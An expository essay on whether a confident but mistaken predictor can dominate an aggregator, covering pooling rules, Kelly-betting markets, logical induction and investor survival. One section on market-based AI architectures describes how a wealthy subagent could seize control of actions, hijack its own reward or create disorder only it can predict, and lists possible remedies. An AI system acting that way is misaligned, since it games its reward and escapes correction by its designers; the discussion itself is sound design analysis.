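# Can a confident but mistaken subagent dominate an aggregated reasoning system?

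## What it means for one component to dominate

An aggregated reasoning system combines the outputs of several predictors into a single judgement. A prediction market combines the bets of its traders, and a Bayesian model average combines the forecasts of rival statistical models. A mixture-of-experts network is a neural network that sends each input to a few of its many sub-networks and blends their outputs. Groups of language models that debate or vote combine written answers. People build such systems because the errors of separate predictors partly cancel, but one predictor that is very confident and wrong may make the combined judgement wrong too.

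*From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) gives the example of a meteorologist who must tell the governor of Florida how likely a hurricane is to hit Miami. Three weather models put the chance at 10%, 25% and 70%, and the governor wants one number. Each weather model is a component, and the meteorologist's rule for combining them is the aggregator. (Components of a single reasoner, such as the parts of one neural network, are its subagents.) A component's weight is how much its output counts in the result. A plain average gives each model a weight of one third and yields 35%. At settlement, when the storm lands or turns away, the meteorologist learns the outcome and can raise the weight of the models that did well.

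*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) models the price of an election contract as an average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by the dollars each trader commits. No one assigns the weights in such a market, and they change when a contract settles because the winners have more to stake next time.

### Three senses of the word

Suppose three equally weighted weather models estimate the chance of a hit. Two correctly put it at 0.6, and the third puts it at 0.001. This extreme, badly mistaken model could dominate in three senses.

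A component could dominate by deciding a single answer, even if its weight stays the same. A governor who evacuates the city whenever the forecast chance exceeds one half would evacuate based on the two accurate models alone. Adding the extreme model's bad forecast lowers the plain average to about 0.40, so she doesn't evacuate.

The extreme model could also hold most of the weight for a while. Suppose that after each storm the aggregator multiplies each component's weight by the probability that component gave to the outcome, then rescales the weights to sum to one. The storm misses four times in ten. The accurate models gave a miss a probability of 0.4 and the extreme model gave it 0.999, so one miss raises the extreme model's share from a third to 56%. A second miss raises it to 76%, and the weighted average for the next storm is then about 0.15, a quarter of the true figure. A single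 hit then cuts the extreme model's share to about half a percent. Such temporary dominance can grow large in markets, where wealth multiplies from one bet to the next. *Non-Equilibrium Economics* (2026) reviews a result by Bouchaud and Farmer showing that successful bold bets make some traders extremely rich for a time and others extremely poor. The price then follows the beliefs of whoever is rich at the time, and it can be far from the plain average of what people think.

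The remaining sense concerns the long run. A component vanishes if its weight falls to zero, survives if its weight stays above some positive level, and dominates if its weight approaches the total. Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025), in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, use "vanish" this way for a trader's wealth. Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, define survival slightly differently. They count a trader as a survivor if her consumption keeps returning to some positive level, however rarely, and call her negligible if the fraction of time she spends there shrinks to zero. When economists write that a trader dominates a market, they usually mean in the long run.

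A component can dominate in one of these senses but not another, so whether a confident, mistaken component "wins" depends on the period considered. The extreme model changes the governor's first decision and has a 40% chance of holding most of the weight after the first storm, but its weight is practically certain to approach zero if storms keep hitting at a rate of 0.6 and the rule stays the same.

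### Influence without weight

A component's share of the weight is also a poor guide to its influence, if influence means how far the judgement would move without it. A component with nine tenths of the weight has no influence by that measure if it agrees with all the others.

The opposite case, in which a component with a tiny weight has a large influence, is more troubling. *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2003) models an economy with one trader who knows the true odds and another who is persistently wrong about growth. The mistaken trader bets on extremely unlikely conditions, including disasters in which everyone would be short of money. Because payments in a disaster are so valuable, disasters count heavily in today's share price, and even a trader with little wealth can shift that price by betting on them. In one numerical example with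 a pessimistic mistaken trader, the accurate trader almost certainly holds nearly all the wealth a quarter of the way through the economy's life. Yet across a wide range of conditions, the share price still swings about five times as much as it would with only one kind of trader.

### Linear and logarithmic pooling

With forecasts, whether weight limits influence depends on the arithmetic. The two most common rules are linear pooling and logarithmic pooling. Linear pooling takes the weighted arithmetic average of the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, with weights w₁ to wₙ that sum to one:

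p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Logarithmic pooling takes the weighted geometric average for each outcome and rescales the results to sum to one. For a yes-or-no question, as Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, explains, this comes to the same thing as averaging the log-odds, where the odds of a probability p are p divided by 1 − p:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁ ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) + … + wₙ ln(pₙ / (1 − pₙ))

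The linear pool of the three storm forecasts is (0.6 + 0.6 + 0.001) / 3, or about 0.40. For the logarithmic pool, a probability of 0.6 has log-odds of 0.41 and a probability of 0.001 has log-odds of −6.91. The average of the three log-odds is −2.03, which converts to a probability of about 0.12. The extreme model's forecast could be lower still, at one in a million.

| Forecast of the extreme model | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
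|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (agrees with the others) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.001 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| 0.000001 | 0.40 | 0.013 |

The linear result hardly changes between the last two rows, while the logarithmic one falls by a factor of nine. A governor who evacuates at any probability above 30% would still evacuate if she relied on the linear pool, however extreme that one model's forecast was, but not if she relied on the logarithmic pool.

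In a linear pool, a component's weight limits its influence. Probabilities lie between zero and one, so a component with a weight of one third can shift the pooled probability by at most one third. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, give an intuition for this limit by treating linear pooling as equivalent to a lottery that picks one component as dictator, with chances equal to the weights. A component with a weight of one third has a one-in-three chance of being picked, however extreme its view.

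Log-odds have no lower bound. Every thousandfold cut in a small probability subtracts another 6.9 from its log-odds, and a third of that is subtracted from the pool's log-odds. A smaller weight reduces this effect but does not eliminate it. With a weight of only 1%, and the rest of the weight at 0.6, a component could still pull the pool down to 0.12 by giving a hit a probability of around 10⁻¹⁰⁶. An exact zero would force the pooled probability to zero whatever the other forecasts were, and Neyman's definition of the logarithmic pool therefore requires every forecast to give every outcome a probability above zero.

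Despite this problem, there is a good case for logarithmic pooling. In an example of Neyman's, a monster hides under one of three beds. One expert has looked under the first bed and another under the second, and neither saw a monster, so each gives the bed they checked a probability of 0.04% and splits the rest evenly between the other two. Linear pooling gives the third bed a probability of about 50%. Logarithmic pooling gives it about 95%, which is far closer to what the two experts jointly know. Neyman also reports that logarithmic pooling typically does better than linear pooling on real data. A very low probability often reflects knowledge, but it affects the logarithmic pool just as much when it comes from a mistake.

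Many neural networks end by adding scores called logits and converting the total into probabilities. Lee and colleagues point out that any such sum corresponds exactly to logarithmic pooling of the parts, so designers of these networks can't simply opt out of it.

### Measuring how wrong a component is

An aggregator that changes weights at settlement needs a measure of error, such as log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to what happened. If the storm hits, a forecast of 0.6 has a loss of 0.51 and a forecast of 0.001 has a loss of 6.9. If the storm misses, the losses are 0.92 and almost zero, respectively, so an overconfident component can look excellent for a while. A forecast of zero for something that then happens has an infinite loss. The market counterpart is bankruptcy. Easley and colleagues note that a trader whose strategy puts nothing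 on some outcome risks losing everything and being unable to recover.

Relative entropy, also known as Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average extra log loss per round from forecasting with a wrong distribution instead of the true one. For a yes-or-no event with true probability q and forecast p, it is

q ln(q / p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q) / (1 − p))

If the true chance is 0.6, a forecast of 0.5 adds an average penalty of 0.02 per storm, and a forecast of 0.001 adds 3.47. Both forecasts are too low, but the second adds a penalty about 170 times as large.

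Regret is a predictor's total loss minus that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. If a pooled forecast has a total log loss of 60 over a season and the best single weather model would have had 55, the regret against the single models is 5. A "no-regret" method's average regret per round shrinks towards zero or below as the rounds go on. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) studies how to learn weights for a logarithmic pool with no regret, which is difficult because a single extreme forecast can add an arbitrarily large loss.

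A forecaster is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on each of a hundred days, it rains on about seventy of them. Overconfidence means stating probabilities that are more extreme, or risks that are smaller, than the facts warrant. A model is overconfident if it keeps giving a probability of 0.001 to storms that hit one time in twenty, and an investor is overconfident if he believes a share's price swings are half their real size. Neither confidence nor disagreement with the majority is a fault in itself. A model that gives a storm 0.001 when the others disagree might be the only one with a working satellite feed. The aggregator cannot determine from one storm whether that model is overconfident or better informed, and even a long record helps only if the future resembles it.

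### The market selection hypothesis

Economists have long had a reason to expect that mistaken components will not last. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that firms survive if they make profits and disappear if they make losses, whether reasoning or luck produced those results. Milton Friedman gave the idea its best-known form in 1953, arguing that natural selection among firms helps to justify the assumption that they maximise profits (quoted in Blume and Easley, 2007, *Market Competition and Selection*). He reasoned similarly about currency speculators. To say that they generally destabilise prices "is largely equivalent to saying that speculators lose money", because they would have to buy high and sell low.

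The economist Paul Cootner extended the argument to forecasts in 1964. Traders who predicted better than average, he wrote, "would accumulate wealth and give their forecasts greater and greater weight". Under this market selection hypothesis, mistaken traders lose money to better-informed ones and so lose influence on the price. Later writers commonly credit Friedman with this version too, which is an error according to Blume and Easley's *The Market Organism*. *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (2026) describes Friedman's selection argument as underpinning the efficient market hypothesis, the view that prices already reflect the available information.

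Alchian, who was more careful than many who came after him, argued that profits go to those who do better than their actual rivals, just as a race has a winner even if every runner loafs. Selection can therefore favour a forecaster who is badly wrong, as long as the others are worse. He also thought luck played a large part. Suppose two million Parisians pair off to toss coins, and each pair plays until the winner of the first toss loses that lead. After ten years of eight-hour days, at one toss per second, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A long run at the top therefore proves little about skill unless we know how many players started.

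Hart and Kreps (1986) quote Friedman's line about speculators in *Price Destabilizing Speculation* and object that speculation is guaranteed to steady prices only under extremely strong conditions. In their example, a commodity usually sells for $10 and very occasionally for $1,000. A warning sign appears before every spike, but nine times in ten the sign is false. Speculators who see it buy 50 units for $500 and lose two fifths of them to waste in storage. Usually they get back $300 or less, and selling their stock can push the price down to $9. One time in ten they collect $30,000. They therefore destabilize prices and usually lose money, but profit overall. Nobody in this example holds a mistaken belief, so it doesn't test the claim that bad forecasters go broke, but it does show that a run of losses is weak evidence of bad forecasting.

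The selection argument requires that mistaken beliefs reduce a trader's wealth and that losing wealth reduces the trader's influence. Kogan and colleagues' pessimist violates the second condition by still moving the share price when nearly broke. Whether the first condition holds depends on the market and on how traders stake their money. Bettors who follow the Kelly rule, staking so as to maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth, provide its cleanest test. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, proved that, other things equal, selection favours accurate beliefs where traders can bet on every possible outcome, and found that it may not do so where they can't.

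## A prediction market whose traders bet their beliefs

A prediction market sells shares that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 40 cents implies a 40% chance. In *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012) studied how much less accurate the market price can be than the best trader's forecasts if every trader follows the Kelly rule. Under their assumptions, a mistaken trader who starts with nearly all the money loses it, at a speed that depends on how wrong the trader is.

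### The Kelly stake

Suppose a trader believes that a storm has a 60% chance of hitting, and a share that pays $1 if it hits costs 50 cents. She expects each dollar she stakes to return $1.20 on average, so staking everything she has would maximize her expected profit. But a single loss would leave her with nothing. Even if she is right about the 60%, her chance of surviving ten such bets is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Small fixed bets would avoid ruin, but they would not grow as her wealth grew.

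Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, a trader who follows the Kelly rule never risks everything on an outcome that she considers uncertain. If she believes the probability is p and the price m is lower, she stakes this fraction of her wealth on the event:

f = (p − m) / (1 − m)

If p is below m, she bets against the event and stakes (m − p) / m. The trader in the example stakes 20%. Over many bets, a Kelly bettor almost certainly ends up richer than an otherwise identical bettor who uses a different rule.

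At a given price, a more confident trader stakes more of her wealth. If the price is 50 cents, a trader who assigns the event a probability of 0.8 stakes 60% of her wealth, and one who assigns it 0.95 stakes 90%. A trader who is certain stakes everything and loses it all the first time she is wrong.

### The price and the posterior

Beygelzimer and colleagues assume that an auctioneer matches buyers with sellers and takes no fee, so total wealth stays constant. Let w₁ to wₙ be the traders' shares of that wealth, which sum to one. Under the Kelly rule, trader i wants to buy wᵢ(pᵢ − m) / (m(1 − m)) shares, where a negative number means selling. The market clears when these orders sum to zero, which happens at the price

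m = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

This is linear pooling with wealth as the weight, but the result depends on how traders bet. If traders have constant absolute risk aversion, meaning that getting richer doesn't make them willing to risk larger sums, the price is a weighted geometric average instead, and a trader's wealth no longer limits how far their extreme belief can move the price.

Settlement then changes the weights in the same way as it did for the three storm models. If the event happens, each trader's wealth is multiplied by pᵢ / m, and if it doesn't, by (1 − pᵢ) / (1 − m). The same two formulas hold for buyers and sellers. They are also Bayes' rule. If wᵢ is the prior probability that trader i has the right model, the posterior probability is wᵢpᵢ / m when the event happens and wᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / (1 − m) when it doesn't. A trader's share of the wealth is therefore the probability that a Bayesian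 with those priors would assign to that trader's model. Nobody in the market performs this calculation, and in the basic model traders never change their beliefs.

The same formulas limit the market's regret. Let L be the market's total log loss and Lᵢ the total log loss of trader i. Multiplying the changes in wealth over all rounds gives trader i a final share of

wᵢ × e^(L − Lᵢ)

Nobody can own more than all the wealth, so this is at most one. Taking logarithms gives

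L ≤ Lᵢ + ln(1 / wᵢ)

where wᵢ is the starting share. A market containing an accurate trader with 1% of the wealth can therefore never have a total log loss more than 4.6 above hers, over any number of rounds. If she starts with a millionth of the wealth, the limit rises only to 13.8. The bound holds even if an adversary picks the outcomes. However, it compares the market with its best trader and not with the truth, so it offers little comfort if every trader is badly wrong. It also gives no protection if the accurate trader has no money.

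Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated a market of 100 Kelly bettors with equal starting wealth and fixed beliefs about an event's probability, drawn at random between zero and one. The true probability was 0.5. Over 150 rounds, the price stayed extremely close to the fraction of rounds so far in which the event had happened. Early on, that fraction can be far from the true probability. After 15 rounds, the event had happened ten times, and the richest traders were those who put its probability at about two thirds. The distribution of wealth matched the theoretical posterior almost perfectly. This implies that, compared with a trader whose belief was two thirds, one whose belief was 0.5 had less than half the wealth, and one whose belief was 0.95 had roughly 1/380.

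### How fast a rich, mistaken trader loses control

Suppose the true chance of an event is 0.6 in every round. One trader believes it is 0.95 and starts with $99, while the other believes it is 0.6 and starts with $1. The opening price is 94.65 cents, very close to the mistaken trader's belief.

He stakes only $6.48 on the event because the price looks nearly fair to him, and she bets 37 cents against it. If the event happens, her wealth falls to 63 cents. If it doesn't, she collects his stake and has $7.48, which raises her share of the wealth from 1% to 7.5%. If the next event doesn't happen either, her share rises to 39%.

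The average speed of this transfer is the relative entropy between the truth and the mistaken belief. Believing 0.95 when the truth is 0.6 costs

0.6 ln(0.6 / 0.95) + 0.4 ln(0.4 / 0.05) ≈ 0.556

nats per round, a nat being the unit of log loss when the logarithm is natural. The logarithm of the ratio between the two fortunes moves by this amount on average. To reach parity, it has to move by ln(99), or about 4.6, which takes about eight rounds. If the rich trader instead believes 0.65, he loses only 0.0054 nats per round and parity takes about 850 rounds.

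| Belief of the rich trader (truth: 0.6) | Average cost per round, in nats | Rounds to parity from a 99% share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.175 | 4 |
| 0.95 | 0.556 | 8 |
| 0.80 | 0.105 | 44 |
| 0.70 | 0.0226 | 200 |
| 0.65 | 0.0054 | 850 |
| 0.61 | 0.0002 | 22,000 |

A grossly overconfident trader therefore loses influence much faster than a slightly mistaken one. When the error is small, halving it cuts the average rate at which the trader falls behind to about a quarter, so the two traders take roughly four times as long to reach equal wealth. Luck also matters a great deal. After 1,700 rounds, twice the expected time to equal wealth, the trader who believes 0.65 would still be the richer of the two about one time in seven.

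The market's total excess log loss ends up about the same whether the mistaken trader loses his influence quickly or slowly. The accurate trader's final share of the wealth is 0.01 × e^(L − Lᵢ), and this approaches one whichever of these mistaken traders she faces, so the excess loss approaches ln(100), or 4.6, in every row of the table. Most of that loss occurs within a few dozen rounds if the rich trader believes 0.95, and over thousands of rounds if he believes 0.65. A rich trader who is slightly wrong keeps his influence for a long time because he adds so little loss in each round.

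Starting wealth matters less than error. If the accurate trader started with a millionth of the wealth instead of a hundredth, she would still catch up with the trader who believes 0.95 after about 25 rounds.

The model treats traders as price takers, who ignore the effect of their own bets on the price. This assumption looks strained for a trader with 99% of the money, because his bets move the price. He might do better by betting strategically, but the calculation assumes he sincerely bets his beliefs.

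### Accurate traders who bet too much

Whether the market selects accurate beliefs also depends on whether accurate traders bet sensibly. Suppose the true chance is again 0.6, and a trader who knows this owns a quarter of the wealth but maximises expected profit instead of following the Kelly rule. The other trader, a Kelly bettor who believes the chance is 0.3, owns the rest. The market clears at 47.5 cents, and at that price she stakes all her wealth while he stakes about 37% of his.

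If the event happens, her share rises to 53%. There is a 40% chance that it doesn't, in which case she goes bankrupt. The mistaken trader then owns everything, and the price stays at 0.3 for good, however often the event happens afterwards. He dominates in the long-run sense despite having much worse forecasts.

A Kelly bettor is guaranteed to come to dominate other kinds of bettors whose log loss is the same or worse. Beygelzimer and colleagues acknowledge that it may also take wealth from bettors who forecast better but size their bets worse, which makes the market price less accurate. They therefore suggest that prediction markets might offer Kelly betting as an explicit option, so that a trader could enter a belief and let the market calculate the stake.

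### Fractional Kelly betting

Many gamblers find the full Kelly stake too volatile and bet only a fraction λ of it, such as a half or a fifth. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that this is the same as betting the full Kelly stake with a different belief:

p′ = λp + (1 − λ)m

A fractional Kelly bettor stakes a fraction λ of the full Kelly bet, which amounts to acting as though the true probability lay between her own estimate and the market price. She ignores the price when λ is one, and accepts it and doesn't bet when λ is zero. Bayesian reasoning can justify the choice of λ. If her belief rests on ten past trials and she thinks the price reflects forty, λ should be 10 / (10 + 40), or 0.2.

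Deferring to the crowd is often wise. In an online forecasting contest called ProbabilitySports, the plain average of the forecasts beat 99.7% of the participants. But deference changes who sets the price. When traders use different fractions, the market clears at

m = (λ₁w₁p₁ + … + λₙwₙpₙ) / (λ₁w₁ + … + λₙwₙ)

The weight on each belief is now wealth multiplied by self-assessed confidence, and an overconfident trader may well rate his own too highly. Suppose two traders are equally rich. One believes the probability is 0.95 and uses the full Kelly stake, while the other correctly believes it is 0.6 and sets λ to 0.2. The price is 0.89, compared with 0.775 if both used the full stake. If the confident trader started with 99% of the wealth, the other would still catch up, but at the average pace she would need about 14 rounds to match his wealth, instead of eight with a full stake.

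The mistaken trader's own modesty protects him much more. Once accurate traders have brought the price to 0.6, a trader who believes 0.95 but sets λ to 0.2 bets as if he believed 0.67. His wealth then shrinks by about 0.011 nats per round instead of 0.556, roughly fifty times more slowly.

A second simulation by Beygelzimer and colleagues is consistent with this. They again ran the market for 150 rounds with a true chance of 0.5, this time with 100 traders using a fraction of 0.2. The event happened 69 times, and wealth ended up considerably more spread out than the Bayesian posterior would be. The price also kept swinging after the overall frequency of the event had settled down. It closely followed a frequency that discounted each past round by 4% for every round since, which halves an outcome's influence after about 17 rounds. The researchers chose the 4% by hand to fit the curve, so it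 describes only this simulation.

They also propose that a trader could learn her own fraction by treating herself and the market as two experts and shifting weight towards whichever has predicted better. If she starts with equal weights, the regret bound guarantees that she loses at most half her wealth, however bad her forecasts are. A mistaken trader who did this would keep some money but lose most of her influence on the price.

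### Many bettors as one mind

A group of Kelly bettors can also model a single reasoner. For example, two of them might trade in an outside market at 40 cents a share. One has $60 and believes the probability is 0.7, so she buys 75 shares. The other has $40 and believes it is 0.2, so he sells about 33. Together they buy about 42 shares on net. A single Kelly bettor with $100 and a belief of 0.5, the wealth-weighted average of their beliefs, would buy the same number.

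The two bettors together still match a single bettor after the bets are settled. If the event happens, the first has $105 and the second has $20, which add up to the $125 a single bettor would have had. The first bettor now owns 84% of the joint wealth, so the average belief rises to 0.62. A Bayesian who began with 60% confidence in one hypothesis and 40% in the other would also have arrived at 84% and 0.62. An outsider who saw only the total bets could not tell whether one person or two had placed them.

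This lets us describe a Bayesian reasoner as a group of subagents who bet against one another, where each subagent's wealth represents the reasoner's confidence in it. A subagent that is confident and wrong loses influence at the rates in the table above. Groups of bettors don't generally bet as a single bettor with their combined wealth and average belief would. If the same two people maximised expected profit, for example, they would together buy about 83 shares, while the single bettor would spend the whole $100 on 250 shares.

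A subagent in this model needs an opinion about every event it bets on, and the reasoner needs to know what its own hypotheses imply. These requirements don't suit mathematics, where a person can know all the axioms and still be unsure what follows from them.

### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) extended the betting model to this kind of uncertainty. Its market sells shares in mathematical sentences. A share is worth $1 if the sentence is true, and its price is the reasoner's probability for the sentence. A theorem prover gradually reveals which sentences are provable. The traders are computer programs, which can profit from inconsistent prices even without determining whether any sentence is true. If a sentence and its negation together cost much less than $1, a program can buy both and profit whichever is true.

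A trader "exploits" the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever. A program that bought one share a day would make 50 cents a day without further risk once the sentence was proved. The prices form a logical inductor if no efficient program can exploit them. A program is efficient if its running time grows at most polynomially with the day number.

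Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer can generate such prices, and their construction depends on limiting each trader's budget. A procedure called the Budgeter shrinks any order that could push a trader's total losses past a fixed limit of b dollars in any outcome the theorem prover hasn't yet ruled out. Past profits add to what a trader may risk. A trader that has lost its whole budget stops trading.

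A second procedure, the TradingFirm, adds up the orders of all the efficient programs, including more programs each day. It multiplies the orders of program number k with budget b by 2^(−k−b), so programs later in the list start with less weight. These weights shrink so fast that all the programs together can never lose more than $2. Finally, the MarketMaker takes the combined orders and finds prices at which the firm can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n, so the firm's total gains can never exceed $1.

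Suppose one program could exploit these prices. Its gains would grow without limit, even after the firm had scaled them down, while all the other programs together could lose at most $2. The firm's total gains would then also grow without limit, which contradicts the $1 cap, so no program can exploit these prices.

A confident but mistaken trader can push a price the wrong way, but only until its budget runs out, and the combined budgets of all such traders are too small to offset a correct trader's profits forever. In the limit, the price of every provable sentence goes to one and the price of every refutable sentence goes to zero. If a sentence is neither provable nor refutable, its price settles strictly between the two, so traders who are certain about it without grounds cannot keep its price at zero or one.

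Prices can also become accurate before proofs are available. For example, a slow computer program might always output 0, 1 or 2, even though there is no general proof that it always will. Each case can be proved by running the program for long enough. The day-n price of the nth case approaches one as n grows, even if proving that case would take until long after day n.

The guarantee concerns prices, not the fate of particular traders. It also holds only in the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no computer can calculate, for each sentence, a day after which its price would stay above 0.99, or any other level below one, if the sentence were provable. Otherwise we could find out whether any sentence was provable by checking its price after that day, which is known to be impossible in general. So although we could calculate that gross overconfidence would lose its lead in about eight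 rounds of the two-trader market, there is no general method for calculating how long a wrong price will last in a logical inductor. A mistaken program near the front of the list also begins with a larger weight than a correct one further back. The researchers describe the running time as "abysmal" and don't intend the algorithm for practical use.

### Subagents that influence their own reward

In all these models, something outside the traders' control settles the bets. But a mind also acts, and its actions affect its observations and rewards. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) reviews AI designs that extend the internal market to actions. It traces these designs to John Holland's "bucket brigade" of the 1980s and Eric Baum's Hayek machine of 1999, and places logical induction in a related line of work that uses markets to model reasoners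 with limited computing power.

In the simplest version, subagents bid at each step for the right to act. The highest bidder pays its bid to the previous winner, takes an action, collects any reward, and then receives the next winner's bid. No subagent can bid more than it owns. A subagent that pays 3, earns a reward of 1 and sells the right to act for 4 makes a profit of 2. If overconfidence leads it to pay 5 instead, it breaks even, and if it pays 6 it loses 1, just as overconfident traders lose money in the betting market.

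Researchers at Harvard built Economy of Minds, a system that coordinates AI agents through bids and rewards instead of a central controller that assigns roles. Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* reports that performance generally fell when the researchers removed parts of the market, such as the auction. This is some evidence that auctions help coordinate agents, but it doesn't test whether an auction removes a rich and mistaken subagent.

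Such a subagent may be able to keep its wealth in a way the storm bettors could not. If it earns money by predicting what the mind will observe, and can also pay to control the mind's actions, it could cause disorder that only it knows how to predict. If wealth also gives influence over which outcomes earn reward, a rich subagent could attach the reward to something it finds easy and keep earning it. Its beliefs about everything else could then be badly wrong without losing it any money. An everyday example might be a person who joins a cult and then looks only for evidence that the cult is right.

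One reply is that if a reward becomes easy to get, other subagents will bid more for the right to act, until the higher price eliminates the profit. To keep profiting, the rich subagent would have to reward something that only it could do, which is harder to arrange. But a subagent that already has most of the wealth may not need a large profit. It could choose a task that everyone can do perfectly and stay rich, because competition doesn't take away what it already has.

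Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh suggest taxing the current winner a fixed fraction of its wealth at every step, to stop subagents from holding on to control. At 1% per step, a winner that earned nothing would lose half its wealth in about 69 steps. But the tax also weakens accurate subagents, because it applies equally to winners that deserve their position.

Designers could also make influence over rewards increasingly expensive, so that spending a hundred times as much doesn't buy a hundred times the reward. They could occasionally give money to randomly chosen subagents, or permanently subsidise some whose rewards depend on a fixed outside signal. Both methods keep rivals in the market, but they sometimes fund bad ones. Other subagents can also still earn money by predicting observations, which might help. A rich subagent could try to prevent this by keeping the mind in a dark room where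 there is nothing to predict, but the others would vote to give that outcome a low reward. Their votes would only matter if the rich subagent didn't already control most of the money.

These replies are design suggestions, not theorems, but there is a proof for one narrow form of the problem. It concerns a sentence that is true exactly when its own market price on day n is below 50 cents, so traders who move the price can also change whether the bet pays. Garrabrant and colleagues require every trader's orders to change smoothly with the price, which prevents a trader from switching abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents. They prove that the prices of a sequence of such sentences approach 50 cents, so closely that no efficient trader can reliably profit from guessing which side the price will fall on. The proof covers bets about the market's own prices, but not a subagent that can act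 on the world outside the market or rewrite the rule that pays it.

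## Investors who learn, and a world that changes

Traders in the basic market of Kelly bettors never change their beliefs, but real investors learn, so a confident, mistaken one might correct itself before it loses its money. In *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos worked out which ways of learning let an investor keep its wealth. They found that an investor whose beliefs are slightly wrong can hold a large share of the wealth for thousands of rounds before losing it. An investor with the right beliefs does better until the world changes and makes those beliefs wrong, but it can then stay dominant for about as long as it had been right.

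### Bayesian and no-regret investors

Prices and payments work as they did for the Kelly bettors. In each round, one of several states occurs, such as a storm hitting or missing Miami, and each state has the same probability every round. Each investor divides all its wealth among assets that each pay out in only one state. Dividing it in proportion to the probabilities the investor assigns to the states is equivalent to betting the Kelly stake.

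A Bayesian investor starts with a finite list of models, each with its own fixed odds for the states. It divides its wealth according to the models' weighted average and updates the weights by Bayes' rule after each round. A no-regret investor needs no list of models. After each round, it shifts its stakes towards the division of wealth that would have paid more. Its regret is how far it falls short of the best constant division in hindsight, and this shortfall has a proven limit even if an adversary picks the states. After T rounds, regret is at most about √T, up to a constant factor, for a simple version of the method, and about ln T for more elaborate versions.

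### Wealth as a difference in regret

Suppose investors A and B put fractions a₁, a₂, … and b₁, b₂, … of their wealth on the states that actually occur. Each round multiplies an investor's wealth by its fraction divided by the price. Both face the same price, so it cancels when we divide A's wealth by B's. Taking logarithms over T rounds gives

ln(W_A / W_B) = (ln a₁ + … + ln a_T) − (ln b₁ + … + ln b_T) + C

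where C is the logarithm of the ratio they started with. Let M be the highest total that any constant division could have reached on the same sequence of states. A's regret R_A is M minus A's total, and B's regret R_B is M minus B's total. M is the same for both, so it cancels too:

ln(W_A / W_B) = R_B − R_A + C

This holds exactly after any number of rounds and for any two strategies. If A and B start with equal wealth and A's regret is 5 higher, A has about 1/150 of B's wealth. An investor therefore survives only if its regret stays at most a constant above every rival's, since a gap that grows without limit, however slowly, shrinks its share of the wealth toward zero.

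A no-regret guarantee is too weak to keep an investor from vanishing. Even an investor that knows the true odds has some regret, because the best division in hindsight also fits chance variation in the outcomes. With two states, this regret averages about 0.5 and doesn't grow with time. A Bayesian whose models include the true one does almost as well. If it starts with ten equally weighted models, it has at most 2.3 more regret, by the regret bound from the Kelly market. But a no-regret investor whose regret grows as ½ ln T has about 1/100 of such a rival's wealth after 10,000 rounds and 1/1,000 after a million, so it vanishes even though its regret is only logarithmic. Constant factors also matter, because an investor with a regret of 2 ln T vanishes against one whose regret is ln T.

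By round 10,000, this investor loses only about 0.00005 nats per round, though its share of the wealth will eventually vanish. Its forecasts are nearly perfect by then, and the price would be barely less accurate if it still held most of the wealth. A component's disappearance from a market is therefore weak evidence that its current forecasts are bad.

Two Bayesian investors can coexist if both include the true model among those they consider. Easley and colleagues simulated one investor with three models and another with the same three plus a fourth. The first gave the true model a starting weight of a third, and the second gave it a quarter. This early advantage never disappeared, and the two ended with about 57% and 43% of the wealth, respectively. Wealth becomes much more concentrated when one investor has better information. *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of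 Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports a betting market of language-model agents in which the agent with a clean sensor ended with at least 99.9% of the wealth in all five runs.

### A list that omits the truth

A Bayesian's weights normally converge on the model on its list that is closest to the truth in relative entropy. If the truth isn't on the list, the Bayesian keeps losing that relative entropy every round, so its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Any no-regret investor's regret grows more slowly, so the Bayesian's share of wealth falls toward zero in competition with such an investor, however small the Bayesian's error.

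Suppose storms hit 70% of the time and the list contains 0.8, 0.9 and 0.3. The closest model is 0.8, and using it loses 0.028 nats per round. The Bayesian could do better with the same list, because a weight of 80% on 0.8 and 20% on 0.3 averages exactly 0.7. But Bayes' rule assumes that a single model is true, so it moves nearly all the weight to 0.8.

How long a slightly wrong investor lasts depends on its rival. Let ε be the difference between the probability it gives a hit and the true probability. Its relative entropy is at least 2ε² per round, so its regret after T rounds is at least 2ε²T plus a constant. Setting this equal to the rival's regret gives the round at which two investors who started with equal shares should have equal shares again. After that, the slightly wrong investor's expected share stays below half and keeps shrinking.

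| Rival | Rival's regret | Survival time, at most of order | If ε = 0.1 | If ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian with the truth on its list | constant | 1/ε² | 100 | 10,000 |
| Fast no-regret investor | ln T | 1/ε³ | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Slow no-regret investor | √T | 1/ε⁴ | 10,000 | 100,000,000 |

These figures leave out constant factors, and the limit of 1/ε³ is higher than necessary. For ε = 0.01, it gives a million rounds, while solving ln T = 2ε²T directly gives about 55,000.

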